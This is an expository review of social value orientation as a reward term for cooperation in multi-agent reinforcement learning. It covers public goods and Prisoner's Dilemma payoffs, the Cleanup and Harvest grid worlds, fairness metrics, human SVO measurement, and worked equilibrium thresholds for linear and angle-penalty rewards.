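# Social value orientation as a method and a baseline for learning to cooperate in general-sum games

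## Why self-interested learners fail to cooperate, and how group outcomes are measured

Social value orientation (SVO) is a measure from social psychology of how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes compared with their own. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs ("agents") learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers in this field have turned SVO into a reward term that depends on how reward is divided among the agents. Some use it to get agents to cooperate when they would otherwise reduce each other's rewards. Others use it as a baseline to compare newer methods against.

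In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not add up to a constant, so all of them can gain or lose together. Chess is not one, because whatever one side wins the other loses. A general-sum game is mixed-motive when the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) takes the term from the economist Thomas Schelling, who meant that each player is both partner and rival to the other, not that the players are unsure what they want.

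*A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses football to explain social dilemmas. If each player gets a bonus for every goal they score, the team is in a mixed-motive game. Everyone still wants to win, but a player with a poor angle may shoot instead of passing. The bonus is still roughly aligned with winning. But if the rival manager offers a far larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, the situation becomes a social dilemma, because what pays each player best now loses the match for the team.

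Game theorists analyse such conflicts using the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies (one per player) in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the players.

### The two-player public goods game

A very small game shows the problem in full. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, use it as their first test. Two players each hold a budget of 1, and player i puts some amount a_i, between 0 and 1, into a common pot. The host multiplies the pot by 1.5 and splits it evenly, so player i ends up with

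p_i = 1 − a_i + 0.75(a₁ + a₂).

A player who contributes one more unit gives up 1 and gets 0.75 back, a loss of 0.25. The other player also receives 0.75, so the pair gains 0.5. These amounts are the same whatever the other player contributes, so contributing nothing is always the best reply, and (0, 0) is the only Nash equilibrium. Each player then ends with 1, for a total of 2. In general, the total is 2 + 0.5(a₁ + a₂), which reaches its maximum of 3 when both contribute everything and end with 1.5 each. If one player contributes everything and the other nothing, the contributor ends with 0.75 and the free-rider with 1.75.

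Du and colleagues list the inequalities that make a two-player game a social dilemma, and these payoffs satisfy all of them. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (1.5 against 1), being exploited (1.5 against 0.75), and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (a total of 3 against 2.5). There must also be greed, meaning that exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with them, or fear, meaning that defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating with one. The public goods game has both (1.75 against 1.5, and 1 against 0.75). This makes cooperation harder than in the Stag Hunt, which has only fear, so a player who trusts the other to cooperate has no reason to defect.

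Learning programs end up in the bad equilibrium without reasoning about it. Suppose both players start at a contribution of 0.5, where each earns 1.25, and both adjust by gradient ascent. At every step, each player moves its contribution in the direction that raises its own payoff, by a tenth of the slope. The slope is −0.25, so contributions fall by 0.025 a step and reach zero after twenty steps. Each adjustment raises the player's own payoff by 0.00625 but lowers the other's by 0.01875, so total welfare falls from 2.5 to 2. If both had instead followed the slope of total welfare, which is +0.5, they would have reached full contribution in ten steps.

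### Learning in games that last

Real dilemmas usually involve a series of choices, and the standard model for these is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward function for each player. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. In the games below, each player sees only part of the state.

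An agent's policy is a function, here a neural network, that maps the agent's observations to probabilities over its actions. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards. Li and colleagues use a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so an apple a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of an apple now.

Policy-gradient learning improves the network in small steps. The agent plays, and the algorithm uses an estimate of long-run value to identify which actions led to more return. It then shifts the network's parameters to make those actions more probable. The direction of the shift that most improves the agent's own return is its individual gradient. This gradient corresponds to the −0.25 in the public goods game, but has one component for every network parameter. It does not include the other players' returns. The learner treats the other players as part of the environment, which makes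 learning harder because their behaviour changes as they learn too.

Cooperation is also harder to carry out in a Markov game than in a matrix game. As Du and colleagues stress, an agent in a Markov game has to learn an entire policy that amounts to cooperating, rather than pick "cooperate" from a list of actions, and how hard that policy is to learn affects the outcome.

A sequential social dilemma is a mixed-motive game played over many steps, in which selfish behaviour benefits each agent in the short run but harms the group in the long run. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of fast test environments, uses a formal definition. The researchers sort policies into cooperating and defecting ones and set three conditions: a group of cooperators earns more per head than a group of defectors, a cooperator earns more among cooperators than among defectors, and fear or greed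 (or both) is present. To check a game, they draw a Schelling diagram, which plots the average reward for cooperating and for defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. Fear is present if the defectors' line is higher when few others cooperate, and greed is present if it is higher when many do.

### Cleanup, Harvest and HarvestPatch

Much of the evidence on SVO comes from three grid-world games in which agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. An agent can also fire a beam at another agent, which reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. McKee and colleagues run episodes of 1,000 steps with five players, each of whom sees a 15 × 15 window around itself.

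Cleanup is a public goods problem. Apples grow in an orchard, but they grow more slowly as a nearby river steadily fills with pollution, and past a certain level they stop growing. An agent can clean the river, but the cleaning action reaches only a short distance, so the agent has to leave the orchard to do it. Cleaning itself earns no reward, so each agent has an incentive to stay in the orchard and let others clean.

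Harvest turns this round: the group needs restraint, not effort. An apple grows back faster when there are more uneaten apples near it, and where none are left nothing grows back. Every agent gains by taking the apple in front of it now. If all of them do so the stock collapses. (The same game also goes by Commons and Commons Harvest.)

HarvestPatch is a variant that makes it easy to identify when an agent is tempted. The apples grow in separate patches, and each apple is within the regrowth radius of every other apple in its patch and of none outside it. Once the last apple in a patch is eaten, the patch never regrows, however many apples remain elsewhere. McKee and colleagues call that last apple "endangered". Eating it gives an agent a certain and immediate reward, while leaving it benefits the agent only if every other agent leaves it too.

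When McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 purely self-interested agents, the agents never learned to cooperate reliably. Returns started out negative because the agents kept shooting each other, then rose as they soon learned to stop. In Cleanup, the collective return settled at −9.9 on average over four populations. In HarvestPatch, where food is available from the start, it settled at 587.6. The best populations in the study got above 1,500 in both games.

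Scores like these are reliably comparable only within one paper, because setups differ. Guo and colleagues, for example, give their agents an 11 × 11 window and use different maps for games with the same names.

### Measuring the outcome

Social welfare is the sum of all agents' rewards from the environment, excluding any added reward terms. This exclusion matters for SVO because an agent with an altruistic reward term may do very well by its own training signal while collecting no apples. Some papers divide the sum by the number of agents, as *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) does when it defines collective return. This changes the size of the numbers but not the ranking of methods.

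The equality score is 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for income inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2n² r̄),

with n agents and mean reward r̄. The median return is the reward of the agent in the middle of the ranking, and the minimum return that of the worst-off agent, the measure that Du and colleagues connect with the philosopher John Rawls.

Take four invented groups of five agents.

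| Group | Rewards | Welfare | Equality | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even shares | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 500 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| One cleaner, four harvesters | 0, 125, 125, 125, 125 | 500 | 0.80 | 125 | 0 |
| One collector | 10, 10, 10, 10, 460 | 500 | 0.28 | 10 | 10 |
| Even and poor | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 300 | 1.00 | 60 | 60 |

The first three groups have the same welfare but different equality scores. (For the group with one collector, the gaps between ordered pairs add up to 8 × 450 = 3,600, and dividing by 2 × 25 × 100 gives G = 0.72.) But equality alone doesn't distinguish the poor group from the best one. The median reveals the collector's effect, since the typical agent in that group gets only 10. But it is higher in the group with one cleaner than in the group with even shares, because the middle agent is a harvester. Only the minimum shows that one agent,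 the cleaner, ate nothing.

McKee and colleagues found that high collective returns could hide severe inequality in their own populations, so they turned to median return.

Two properties of the equality score affect how to read published figures. First, with non-negative rewards its lowest value is 1/n, not 0, so a group of five in which one agent takes everything still scores 0.2. The range is even narrower in the public goods game, where the most unequal outcome, 1.75 against 0.75, scores 0.8. Every result in that game therefore falls between 0.8 and 1, and a gap of a few hundredths is larger than it looks. Second, the formula divides by the mean reward, so the score means little when the mean is near zero or negative, as it is for selfish agents in Cleanup.

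### Changing the reward or changing the gradient

A designer who wants a better result than selfish learning gives can intervene at two points. One is the reward, which both SVO and reward exchange change. In reward exchange, which Guo and colleagues include in their suite, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and the others split the rest equally. At s = 1 the rewards are unchanged, and at s = 1/n all n agents receive the same reward. The learning algorithm stays the same, but the agents are now learning a different game with its own equilibria.

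Gradient-alignment methods change the update instead of the rewards. They combine each agent's individual gradient with the collective gradient, the direction that most improves the group's return. In the public goods game, the two players' individual gradients are (−0.25, −0.25) and the collective gradient is (0.5, 0.5), which points in the opposite direction, even though both players would earn more by following the collective gradient. SVO needs the other agents' rewards to compute its added term, and Li and colleagues state that their gradient method also needs them during training.

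Researchers usually compare both kinds of method with two baselines: selfish training, in which each agent pursues its own return, and collective training, in which all agents pursue the group's return. Li and colleagues call these Simul-Ind and Simul-Co, and Guo and colleagues refer to individual and common rewards. Selfish training is the default if the designer does not intervene. Collective training is not an upper bound on how well a group can do. When all agents receive the same reward, they cannot tell from it whose action earned it, and Du and colleagues note that some agents may then become lazy. Collective training can also reach a high total by sacrificing one agent's return, as with the cleaner above.

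The selfish and collective reference runs can also differ in more than their objective. For Cleanup and Harvest, Li and colleagues used welfare plus a term meant to favour even shares as the collective objective. They also gave each selfish agent its own network, while the agents under every other method shared one. Any gap between selfish and collective training in those two games therefore mixes the effects of the objective and of sharing a network.

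## How social value orientation is measured in people and written into a reward

A player may contribute nothing in a public goods game because they want more money, fear that the other player will contribute nothing, or want to finish ahead. The choice alone doesn't show which motive is behind it. To separate such motives, the psychologists David Messick and Charles McClintock used decomposed games in the 1960s, in which a person picks one of several ways to divide points between themselves and someone else. The other person can't change the points each option gives, so the chooser doesn't have to predict what they will do. *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) cites Messick and McClintock's 1968 paper for the assumption behind SVO research that some people weigh others' outcomes as well as their own.

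The triple-dominance measure, a nine-item questionnaire from 1997, still works this way. One item offers three options: 500 points each, 560 for oneself and 300 for the other, or 490 for oneself and 90 for the other. The first is the prosocial choice and the second is the individualistic one. The third gives both people less than they could have had but puts the chooser 400 points ahead, so it appeals only to someone competitive. A person who makes the same type of choice on at least six of the nine items gets that label.

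In 1973, Donald Griesinger and James Livingston represented these motives as directions on a plane. The horizontal axis shows one's own payoff and the vertical axis the other person's, and a person prefers whichever option lies furthest in the direction of their motive. Individualism is at 0°, prosociality at 45°, altruism at 90° and competition at −45°. The distance of an option along the direction θ is cos θ times one's own payoff plus sin θ times the other's. Researchers later used this formula as a reward for artificial agents. In 1984, Wim Liebrand based a questionnaire called the ring measure on the same model. People make 24 choices between two divisions, and their angle is calculated from the total points they give to themselves and to the other person.

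### From six choices to an angle

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) describes a slider measure with six items. It is built from the ideal division for each of four motives: 50 for oneself and 100 for the other (altruistic), 85 and 85 (prosocial), 100 and 50 (individualistic), and 85 and 15 (competitive). These four points lie on a circle around (50, 50). Six straight lines connect them, and each line is an item on which the person marks the point they like best. Here are the choices of an invented respondent, with the payoff to self first.

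| Item | One end | Other end | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 68, 58 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 75, 75 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 93, 68 |

The mean is 84.33 for self and 70.17 for the other. Subtracting 50 from each moves the origin to the centre of the circle, and the score is

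SVO = arctan(20.17 / 34.33) = 30.4°.

Scores above 57.15° count as altruistic, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic, and those below −12.04° as competitive. This respondent is therefore prosocial. If they had taken 100 and 50 on the last two items, their score would have been 18.1°, which is individualistic.

These boundaries look odd because the six lines cover only part of the circle. Someone who always gives the other person as much as possible scores 61.39° rather than 90°, and a perfect competitor scores −16.26° rather than −45°. A designer therefore cannot use a slider score directly as an agent's reward angle. An agent with a linear reward at 61.39° would give its own payoff a weight of 0.48, whereas the person with that score gave their own payoff no weight.

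A larger mismatch is that a linear reward can describe the wish for a large total but not the wish for equal shares. A weighted sum of two payoffs changes steadily along a straight line, so it is highest at one end or equal everywhere. An agent with a linear reward would therefore never strictly prefer the 75–75 split in item 5, or either of the other two midpoints that the respondent chose. Every such agent with an angle between about 23.2° and 45° would give the same six answers and score 37.09°. Murphy and colleagues used nine further items to separate the two wishes in people. Of 79 consistently prosocial people, 54% were closer to wanting equal shares and 45% to wanting a large total.

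The slider gives repeatable scores. When 46 people took it twice, a week apart, the two sets of angles correlated at 0.915. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.) The ring measure's scores correlated at 0.599, but its two sessions were two weeks apart, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent test with 88 students, used a longer interval than earlier studies and also found the slider the most reliable. It reports one weakness, that the slider sorts random answers unevenly into the categories. For example, a person who marks the middle of every line without reading would score 22.6°, just inside the prosocial range.

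In Murphy and colleagues' two slider sessions, 58% and 64% of people were prosocial, 39% and 34% were individualistic, and 2–3% were competitive. Nobody was an altruist, so the sample has no counterpart to the 90° agents that appear in much of the machine-learning work.

### The given matrix and the effective matrix

Interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed, explains how a player's orientation affects their behaviour in a game. The rules of the game set a "given" matrix of payoffs. Each player transforms it according to their preferences about who gets what, and acts on the resulting "effective" matrix. McKee and colleagues base their agents' design on this theory. The environment's reward is the given payoff, and a term added to that reward is the transformation.

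The table shows the effect in the two-player public goods game when each player contributes either everything or nothing. It lists one player's payoffs under the game's rules, then after three transformations with the cos θ and sin θ weights.

| This player / other player | Given | Prosocial (45°) | Altruistic (90°) | Competitive (−45°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes / contributes | 1.50 | 2.12 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
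| Contributes / withholds | 0.75 | 1.77 | 1.75 | −0.71 |
| Withholds / contributes | 1.75 | 1.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Withholds / withholds | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the given matrix, withholding gives a player a higher reward than contributing, whatever the other player does. A prosocial or altruistic player values contributing more in either case. For a competitor, the advantage of withholding rises from 0.25 in the given matrix to 0.71.

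The money each player receives has not changed. An altruist who contributes while the other player withholds values the outcome at 1.75 but receives 0.75, and only the 0.75 counts towards social welfare.

### How well orientation predicts cooperation

Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009) pooled 82 studies in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* and found an average correlation of 0.30 between SVO and cooperation. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that goes with the measure, so SVO accounts for about 9% of the differences in how much people cooperate. The correlation was 0.23 (about 5%) when participants played for real money and 0.39 when they did not. Part of the link in unpaid studies may therefore come from people being generous when they have no money to lose. Murphy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.239, close to that of the paid studies,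 when 100 people took the slider test and then played a single anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma, with a lottery deciding whose choices paid out in cash.

The correlation was also slightly higher in games where people give to a common pot (0.29) than in games where they take from a common stock (0.22). Cleanup resembles the giving games and Harvest the taking games. Balliet and colleagues expected a larger effect in one-shot games than in repeated ones but did not find one.

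The later meta-analysis by Pletzer and colleagues covered 39 studies with 5,521 participants and found almost the same correlation between orientation and cooperation, 0.317. Prosocial people expect more cooperation from others (a correlation of 0.207), and people who expect cooperation cooperate more themselves (0.626). In a model that included these expectations, 0.121 of the 0.317 ran through them and the remaining 0.196 ran directly from orientation to behaviour. Expecting cooperation correlated with cooperating at 0.684 among prosocials and 0.581 among individualists and competitors, a difference that was not statistically significant.

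A correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 is small, but other personality measures do no better. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of 51 traits in six economic games and found average correlations from −0.18 to 0.26.

### Orientation estimated from traffic

In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) estimated drivers' angles from recorded positions of cars on US Highway 101 instead of from questionnaires. Their model treats a merge as a game in which each driver maximises cos φ times their own reward plus sin φ times the other driver's, where φ is the driver's orientation. The researchers learned the reward functions from the driving data. Their program then predicts the path a driver would take at each of several candidate angles and picks the angle whose path best matches the real one.

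They tested the predictions on 92 merges. Errors were scaled so that the baseline, a model in which each driver treats the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lane, had an error of 1. Modelling the merge as a game between purely selfish drivers gave an error of 0.947. Giving each driver the single angle that best fitted the whole merge cut this to 0.821, and updating the angle during the merge cut it to 0.753. The paper's headline figure is a 25% improvement over the baseline, but 5 points of that come from modelling the merge as a game, even with selfish drivers. Compared with the selfish game, updating the angle removes about a fifth of the error.

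In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe in detail, the car in the through lane at first leaves no gap and looks selfish. A few seconds later it drops back and its estimated angle turns prosocial, then it closes the gap and looks selfish again. Merging drivers also looked more competitive than the others. A stable trait would not change twice in one merge, so the angle here describes what a driver is doing in a particular situation, not the kind of trait the slider is meant to measure. It may also pick up behavior unrelated to social preferences, since a driver who falls back because they are looking at the radio would look prosocial too. The prediction results are good evidence that this one parameter helps predict what drivers will do, but weaker evidence that it measures how much they care about each other.

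Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, found something similar in a simple game where one person controls a pedestrian and another a car, and each wants to cross first without a collision. They recorded 3,456 rounds among 96 people and computed both players' angles at every moment. In the best rounds, the two angles soon added up to about 90°, which happens when one player claims priority and the other yields. In rounds that ended in a collision, the sum stayed below 90°. The angles are computed from the state of the game, so they partly restate who is giving way. The finding still points to a problem that more altruism cannot solve, because two players at 90° would both wait.

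### From people to learning agents

This research applies to agents only to a limited extent. Nobody assigns people an orientation at random, and prosocial people differ from selfish ones in other ways too, including what they expect of others. A designer who changes an agent's θ changes only its reward. The agent can learn to expect cooperation only from its experience in training, and in a population that starts out defecting, that experience gives it little reason to. So the part of the correlation between orientation and cooperation in people that depends on expectations may be missing in agents, or their expectations may work against cooperation.

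People also adjust their preferences to another person's intentions or past behaviour, which *Reciprocity as an Individual Difference* (Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy, 2013) studied experimentally. An agent with a fixed θ, however, has the same preferences towards a partner who shares as towards one who exploits it.

The studies also do not measure social welfare, which matters most here. They record whether a person picks a cooperative option already on the screen, whereas an agent in Cleanup must first learn how to cooperate, and giving weight to the others' rewards does not teach it to do so. The human evidence gives a reason to try SVO and a formula to start from, but it cannot be used to predict how many apples a group of agents will collect.

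### Two ways to write the reward

For an agent i with reward rᵢ, let m be the mean reward of the other agents. Linear SVO replaces the agent's reward with

Uᵢ = cos θ · rᵢ + sin θ · m.

With two players, this is the formula Schwarting and colleagues use for drivers. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) note in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* that most SVO models are linear. Their version uses weights that add up to 1 instead of a cosine and a sine, which gives the same preferences on a different scale. At 45°, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0.71 and 0.71.

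The angle penalty of McKee and colleagues keeps the agent's own reward whole and subtracts a term for missing a target:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ_target − atan(m / rᵢ)|.

The arctangent is the reward angle, which describes how reward is currently divided. The weight w sets how heavily the agent is penalized for a gap between this angle and its target.

Suppose an agent in a group of five gets 4 and the others get 0, 1, 1 and 2, so that m = 1. The reward angle is atan(1/4) = 14.0°. At a target of 45° the gap is 31.0°, or 0.54 radians. With w = 0.2, the weight McKee and colleagues chose for HarvestPatch, and angles in radians, the penalty is 0.11. (The unit matters, because the same w applied to degrees would make the penalty 57 times as large.)

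| Orientation | Linear SVO | Angle penalty, w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.00 | 3.95 |
| 45° | 3.54 | 3.89 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 3.73 |

The same angle means different things in the two formulas. At 90°, a linear agent ignores its own reward, while an agent with the angle penalty still gets full reward for every apple it eats, minus a small penalty for eating while others go without. At 0°, a linear agent is purely selfish, while the angle penalty lowers an agent's reward whenever the others earn anything, which makes it slightly spiteful.

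At 45°, the angle penalty and linear SVO can even disagree about whether the others should earn more. If the example is reversed, so that the agent gets 1 and the others average 4, the reward angle is 76.0°. This is as far above the target as the angle was below it before, so the penalty is again 0.11. If the others' mean then fell to 1, the penalty would vanish and the agent would be better off by 0.11, whereas a linear agent would lose 2.12. The angle penalty therefore gives the agent some of the preference for equality that linear SVO lacks, even when equality is reached only by lowering the others' rewards.

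With linear SVO, a "prosocial" agent at 45° maximises the joint total only when there are two players. The formula averages the other agents' rewards, so in a group of five, a 45° agent gives its own reward a weight of 0.71 and each other agent's a weight of 0.18. Weighting all five equally requires tan θ = 4, or θ = 76.0°.

The angle penalty also does not depend on the overall size of the rewards. If everyone in the first example got ten times as much, the reward angle would still be 14.0° and the penalty still 0.11, against a reward of 40. The linear reward would grow tenfold. For rewards of zero or more, the penalty at w = 0.2 can never exceed 0.31 in a single step. That is less than the reward for one apple, but the penalty applies at every step, so at its maximum it cancels an apple in a little over three steps. Negative rewards cause a different problem because a ratio loses their signs.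 If everyone loses 1, the reward angle is 45°, the same as if everyone had gained 1.

The most practical difficulty is that rewards in these games are usually zero. On most steps nobody eats, so the reward angle is the arctangent of 0/0, which is undefined. When only the agent eats, the angle is 0°, and when only another agent eats, it is 90°. A group that shared its apples equally over a minute would therefore look very unfair on any step when only one agent ate. McKee and colleagues smooth the rewards over time before computing the angle. For illustration, suppose each apple is worth 1 and each agent keeps a running total that shrinks by 5% a step. An agent that ate one apple ten steps ago then has 0.60. If one of the four others ate an apple two steps ago and the rest ate none, their mean is 0.23, and the reward angle is 20.6° instead of undefined. The rate at which the total shrinks affects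 what counts as fair, because it determines how long an eaten apple continues to influence the angle.

Wei and colleagues, who add their own fairness term to SVO, handle the timing problem by applying their formula to each agent's discounted future return instead of its reward at one step. Linear SVO needs neither remedy, because the discounted sum of its rewards is cos θ times the agent's own return plus sin θ times the others' mean return. Agents can therefore take turns eating without being penalized for unequal rewards at any one step.

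## What theory says about the equilibria of agents with a social value orientation

In small games, algebra gives the exact angle or weight at which an SVO term makes cooperation stable. The thresholds below for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game come from applying the two reward formulas, not from a published paper.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows one player's payoffs in this game and after three transformations. The 0.79 in the last two columns is 45° in radians.

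| This player / other player | Given | Linear SVO, 25° | Angle penalty, 45° target | Angle penalty, 90° target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates / cooperates | 3 | 3.99 | 3 | 3 − 0.79w |
| Cooperates / defects | 0 | 2.11 | −0.79w | 0 |
| Defects / cooperates | 5 | 4.53 | 5 − 0.79w | 5 − 1.57w |
| Defects / defects | 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 − 0.79w |

Under linear SVO, cooperating against a defector lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4, so the player prefers to cooperate when 4 sin θ > cos θ, which holds when θ is above 14.0°. Against a cooperator, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3, so the player prefers it only when tan θ > 2/3, or θ is above 33.7°. Above 33.7°, cooperation is therefore dominant, meaning it is the best reply to anything the other player does.

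Between 14.0° and 33.7°, each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does, which makes the game Chicken. In its two pure equilibria, where neither player randomises, one player cooperates and the other defects. This small amount of altruism raises the total payoff from 2 to 5, but the defector gets all 5. In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. At 25°, each cooperates 59% of the time and the expected total is 4.84.

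The angle penalty with a 45° target works differently. When both players defect, they get 1 each, so the split is equal and neither is penalised. A player who switches to cooperating loses that 1 and is penalised for the unequal result. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium at any weight, and raising the weight increases the loss from switching. Mutual cooperation becomes a second equilibrium once the penalty for exploiting a cooperator exceeds the gain of 2, which happens above w = 2/0.785 ≈ 2.55.

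When there are two equilibria, learners may end up at either one. Suppose both players start by cooperating half the time, at random. A cooperator and a defector then each face an unequal split half the time, so the expected penalties cancel and defecting is better by 1.5 at every weight. Agents that follow this gradient will drift towards mutual defection. At w = 4, cooperating is better only if the other player cooperates more than 78% of the time.

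A 90° target removes this trap because it also penalizes mutual defection. Cooperation is the better response to a defector when w is above 1.27, and to a cooperator when w is above 2.55. Cooperation is therefore dominant above 2.55, and between the two weights the game is again Chicken.

These weights depend on the scale and zero point of the payoffs. Dividing every payoff by ten also divides the thresholds by ten. Adding 10 to every payoff turns 5 and 0 into 15 and 10, whose ratio is closer to 1, so the threshold for mutual cooperation under the 45° target rises from 2.55 to 10.1. Neither change affects the thresholds for linear SVO. The weights of 0.2 and 0.1 that McKee and colleagues use in their grid worlds cannot be compared with 2.55, because their penalty applies at each of 1,000 steps.

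### The public goods game

In the two-player public goods game, contributing one more unit lowers a player's own payoff by 0.25 and raises the other player's by 0.75. Under linear SVO, contributing increases the player's utility when 0.75 sin θ > 0.25 cos θ, which means θ must be above 18.4°. The payoff changes don't depend on how much the other player contributes, so contributing nothing is dominant below 18.4°, contributing everything is dominant above it, and the game becomes Chicken at no angle.

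With the angle penalty and a 45° target, contributing nothing remains an equilibrium at any weight, because two players who each keep their budget of 1 already have equal payoffs. At full contribution, contributing slightly less raises a player's own payoff but makes the payoffs unequal, and the penalty deters this only above w = 0.75. Above that weight, every pair of equal contributions is an equilibrium, from zero to the full budget. When contributions differ, the more generous player can always gain by contributing less, since that raises their own payoff and narrows the gap between the two payoffs. The less generous player may raise their contribution to match if the weight is high enough. The contributions they settle on depend on where they started, and the reward has no term that favours a larger total payoff.

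With a 90° target, the first small contribution raises a player's utility only if w exceeds 0.5, and the last only if w exceeds 0.75. The threshold rises because the penalty depends on the ratio of the two payoffs, and the same contribution changes that ratio less when both payoffs are higher. At w = 0.6, two players contribute 0.4 each and the total payoff is 2.4, less than halfway from the selfish total of 2 to the maximum of 3. Full contribution becomes an equilibrium at w = 0.75, but it is a player's best reply to a free-rider only above w = 0.91.

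A "prosocial" agent at 45° therefore contributes everything under one formula and may contribute nothing under the other, so readers can't tell which game the agents were playing if a paper reports only the angle.

### A fairness term that does not accept equal poverty

The 45° target is limited because it scores only how the payoffs are divided. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses proportional fairness, an idea from telecommunications, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of everyone's payoffs. The logarithm rises with the payoff, so a higher payoff for any player is always better, but an extra unit counts for more when it goes to a player whose payoff is low. Each player maximises the logarithm of their own payoff plus α times the sum of the logarithms of the others' payoffs.

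Write T for the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and S for being exploited. Xu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when α reaches

(log T − log R) / (log R − log S),

or at α = 0 if T is no larger than R, as in the Stag Hunt. In the public goods game with only full or zero contributions, T = 1.75, R = 1.5 and S = 0.75, which gives 0.22. Linear SVO needs to give the other player's payoff a third as much weight as one's own. The logarithmic version looks cheaper, but the theorem covers only the cooperative equilibrium. By the same method, mutual withholding survives until α reaches 0.51, so for weights between 0.22 and 0.51 both outcomes are stable. Unlike with the 45° angle penalty, though, a large enough weight does remove the bad one. If players can contribute any amount, the threshold is 1/3 at both ends, exactly as under linear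 SVO.

The logarithm also requires all payoffs to be strictly positive. The Prisoner's Dilemma above violates this requirement because it has a payoff of 0. In Cleanup, the payoff of an agent that has eaten nothing or been hit by a beam would violate it too, so the rewards would have to be shifted first, and the shift would affect what counts as fair.

### The selfishness level

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Krzysztof Apt and Guido Schäfer (2011) ask how much altruism a given game needs. They add α times social welfare to every player's payoff and define the game's selfishness level as the smallest α for which some welfare-maximizing outcome is a pure Nash equilibrium.

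Apt and Schäfer compute the selfishness level from the ways a player could gain by leaving a socially optimal outcome. Each such deviation has an appeal factor, which is the player's gain divided by the group's loss. The largest appeal factor is the smallest α that makes that outcome an equilibrium. In the two-player public goods game, a player who holds back one unit gains 0.25 and the pair loses 0.5, so the selfishness level is 0.5.

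This corresponds to 18.4° in linear SVO. Social welfare includes the player's own payoff, so at α = 0.5 a player gives their own payoff a weight of 1.5 and the other's 0.5. The ratio is 1/3, the tangent of 18.4°. For n players, the conversion is

tan θ = (n − 1)α / (1 + α).

The Prisoner's Dilemma above has a selfishness level of 2, since a defector gains 2 and the pair loses 1, and the formula gives 33.7° as before. For any α, tan θ stays below n − 1, the value at which a player weighs everyone equally. The selfishness level therefore covers only angles below 45° for two players and below 76.0° for five, which excludes a linear agent at 90°.

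An SVO angle that works in a small group can fail in a larger one, depending on how the game distributes the benefits of cooperation. Apt and Schäfer show that a public goods game with multiplier c has a selfishness level of (1 − c/n)/(c − 1), which rises with the number of players n. With five players and the same multiplier of 1.5, the level is 1.4, which corresponds to 66.8° in linear SVO. Five linear agents at 45° would therefore contribute nothing, although two would contribute everything. In Apt and Schäfer's n-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator pays c and every other player gains b, so adding players increases the total benefit and lowers the selfishness level, c/(b(n − 1) − c). But linear SVO averages the other players' payoffs, and their average gain is always b, so the threshold stays at tan θ = c/b for any number of players.

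For some games the selfishness level is infinite. In Apt and Schäfer's example of a tragedy of the commons, each player takes a share sᵢ of a resource and earns sᵢ times the fraction left. Welfare is highest when the players take half in total. If two players take 0.25 each and one then takes 0.01 more, that player gains 0.0024 and their combined payoff falls by 0.0001. The ratio of the gain to the loss, called the appeal factor, is 24. For an increase of 0.001, it is 249. The player's gain shrinks roughly in proportion to the increase, while the group's loss shrinks with its square, so no finite α is large enough to deter every small increase.

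The infinite selfishness level overstates how hard it is to get close to the optimum in this game. When two linear SVO players are in equilibrium, each has a share of 1/(3 + tan θ). Selfish players reach 89% of the maximum welfare, and players at 26.6° reach 98%. Only the exact optimum requires 45°. The selfishness level measures the altruism needed to reach that optimum, so a designer who accepts slightly lower welfare may need much less altruism.

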